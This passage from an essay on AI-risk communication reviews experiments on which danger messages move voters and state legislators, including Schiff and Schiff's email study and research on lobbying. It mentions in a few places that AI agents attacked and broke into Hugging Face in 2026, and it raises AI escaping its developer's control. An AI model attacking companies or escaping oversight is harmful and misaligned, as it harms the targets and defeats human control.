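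Three messages are a small sample of the ways to describe a danger. One message about mental health, in which a chatbot that seemed a good therapist made someone doubt reality, scored so badly that it pulled its theme's average down from about zero, the midpoint of the scale. A different message about losing control of AI might have improved the score for existential risk, particularly after the summer of 2026, when campaigners could name a company that AI agents had attacked.

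The experiment did not test the psychological explanation, so it is less certain than the ranking. If people reject messages that remind them of death, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have failed too, but they had modest success. They appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. That appeal may interest witnesses who need Republican votes, since weapons are also the usual example of AI misuse.

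In Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups, participants cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, because many thought it was up to them to retrain. The best-scoring theme may therefore be a poor way to get people to write to their representatives. Worry about jobs is even less likely to lead to rules against catastrophe, because a legislator whose voters demand protection from unemployment may offer them training or compensation, which would do nothing to stop an AI system from escaping its developer's control.

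### Stories and facts for state legislators

Experiments on officials are rarer, and the best-known one on AI predates ChatGPT. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. They wrote six emails by combining three kinds of content (a story, expert information or, for the control group, background on the think tank) with two frames (economic and technological competition, or ethics).

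Each email invited the legislator to a webinar that December. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives two examples of the stories, one about growing competition between the United States and China and one about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Legislators who got expert information received neutral facts with fact sheets. The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar.

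Expert information increased engagement by 28% over the control email, and stories increased it by 34% (30% in the 2024 article). The ethical frame worked as well as the economic one, regardless of party. Offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did those in states with less experience of AI policy.

These are relative increases, so their practical importance depends on how many offices responded to the control email. With a hypothetical control response rate of 5%, a 34% increase would bring the rate to 6.7%, a gain of 1.7 percentage points, or one extra office for about every 59 emails. With a hypothetical rate of 20%, the gain would be 6.8 points, or one extra office for about every 15 emails.

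The gap between stories and facts is tiny at either rate. About 2,400 offices received each kind of content, so the difference between 28% and 34% would be about 7 offices at the lower rate and 29 at the higher one. Schiff and Schiff are therefore right not to claim that stories beat facts. Still, the result fits equally poorly with the view that officials mainly need more technical information and the view that only a good story will do.

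A click shows that someone in the office was curious enough to look. That person may have been an assistant, and may have been looking for arguments against regulation. Attending a webinar takes more effort and is better evidence of interest, but neither a click nor attendance shows that the legislator understood the material, changed their mind or voted differently. *Which information do politicians pay attention to?* also uses clicks, in a Danish experiment that emailed election candidates an offer of a report on climate change or schools. It reasonably treats a click as a sign of attention.

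Experiments on other subjects have had mixed results. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomized trials about substance use, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails. The recipients had already championed the issue, so they may have been easier to interest than legislators in general. In four trials of emails about climate change, US policymakers clicked more often on a plain message than on versions with emotional language, prominent numbers or appeals to what others were doing. A story about a person may hold an official's attention better than emotional wording does, but the difference in subject could also explain the results.

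None of the stories that Schiff and Schiff mention was about losing control of AI. In 2021 briefers had no real case of this to describe, whereas they could describe how police arrested Robert Williams by mistake. The attack on Hugging Face, in which agents broke into the company, is now such a case, but a story about it may not interest legislators as much as one about a mistaken arrest.

### From a survey to a council chamber

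*Limits of Lobbying* is more useful than click counts to someone who wants to influence a vote, because it measures the positions that legislators took in public. It reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two American state legislatures. Expert information from lobbyists had no detectable effect, but the same kind of information did when it came from a member of the legislature's own staff. The bills were not about AI, but the finding fits Andy Burnham's change of tone in November 2026, which followed a warning from his government's own AI Security Institute, though it also followed a cyberattack.

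If the result applies to AI, Altman and Amodei may be poor messengers even when they are right, because legislators know they run AI companies. The two executives might have more influence by persuading a government's own scientists, who would then brief the minister.

The studies of the public agree that material about catastrophe can make people more worried about AI, at least for an hour. Hoes and Gilardi have the best evidence for this because they randomly assigned people to read the headlines. This is compatible with Trippenbach and colleagues' advice to avoid the subject of extinction, since a person can come to believe that extinction is more likely and still find a message about jobs a better reason to sign a petition. Similarly, a quarter of the voters in Jain's poll expected extinction but didn't make AI a priority.

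Belief and mobilisation matter at different points in politics. A campaign that wants thousands of people to write to Congress competes with everything else they care about, so it may need the message about jobs. Committee members are already considering the subject and need to know which danger a bill is meant to prevent. A witness who talks about jobs because that message did well in a test could lead them to support a bill that addresses the wrong danger.

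Participants in most of these experiments heard only one side. People who read Hoes and Gilardi's existential headlines saw nobody deny the risk, whereas the Security Council heard Yann LeCun deny it in 2024 and Michael Kratsios reject global rules in 2026. Kestin's audience became more worried on average despite hearing objections, but most of those objections came from the man who was there to discuss the book with its author. Effects found in one-sided experiments could shrink or disappear once the other side replies.

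A parliament's research service could easily run a better test. It could send each member's office one of two accounts of loss of control, one based on the attack on Hugging Face and the other on a forecast, and then count the questions and amendments that followed. The House of Commons has 650 members, enough to detect a large effect. The test would be harder to run in the Security Council, which has only fifteen members, who all hear the same briefers. Many of them also arrive with speeches written before the briefing.
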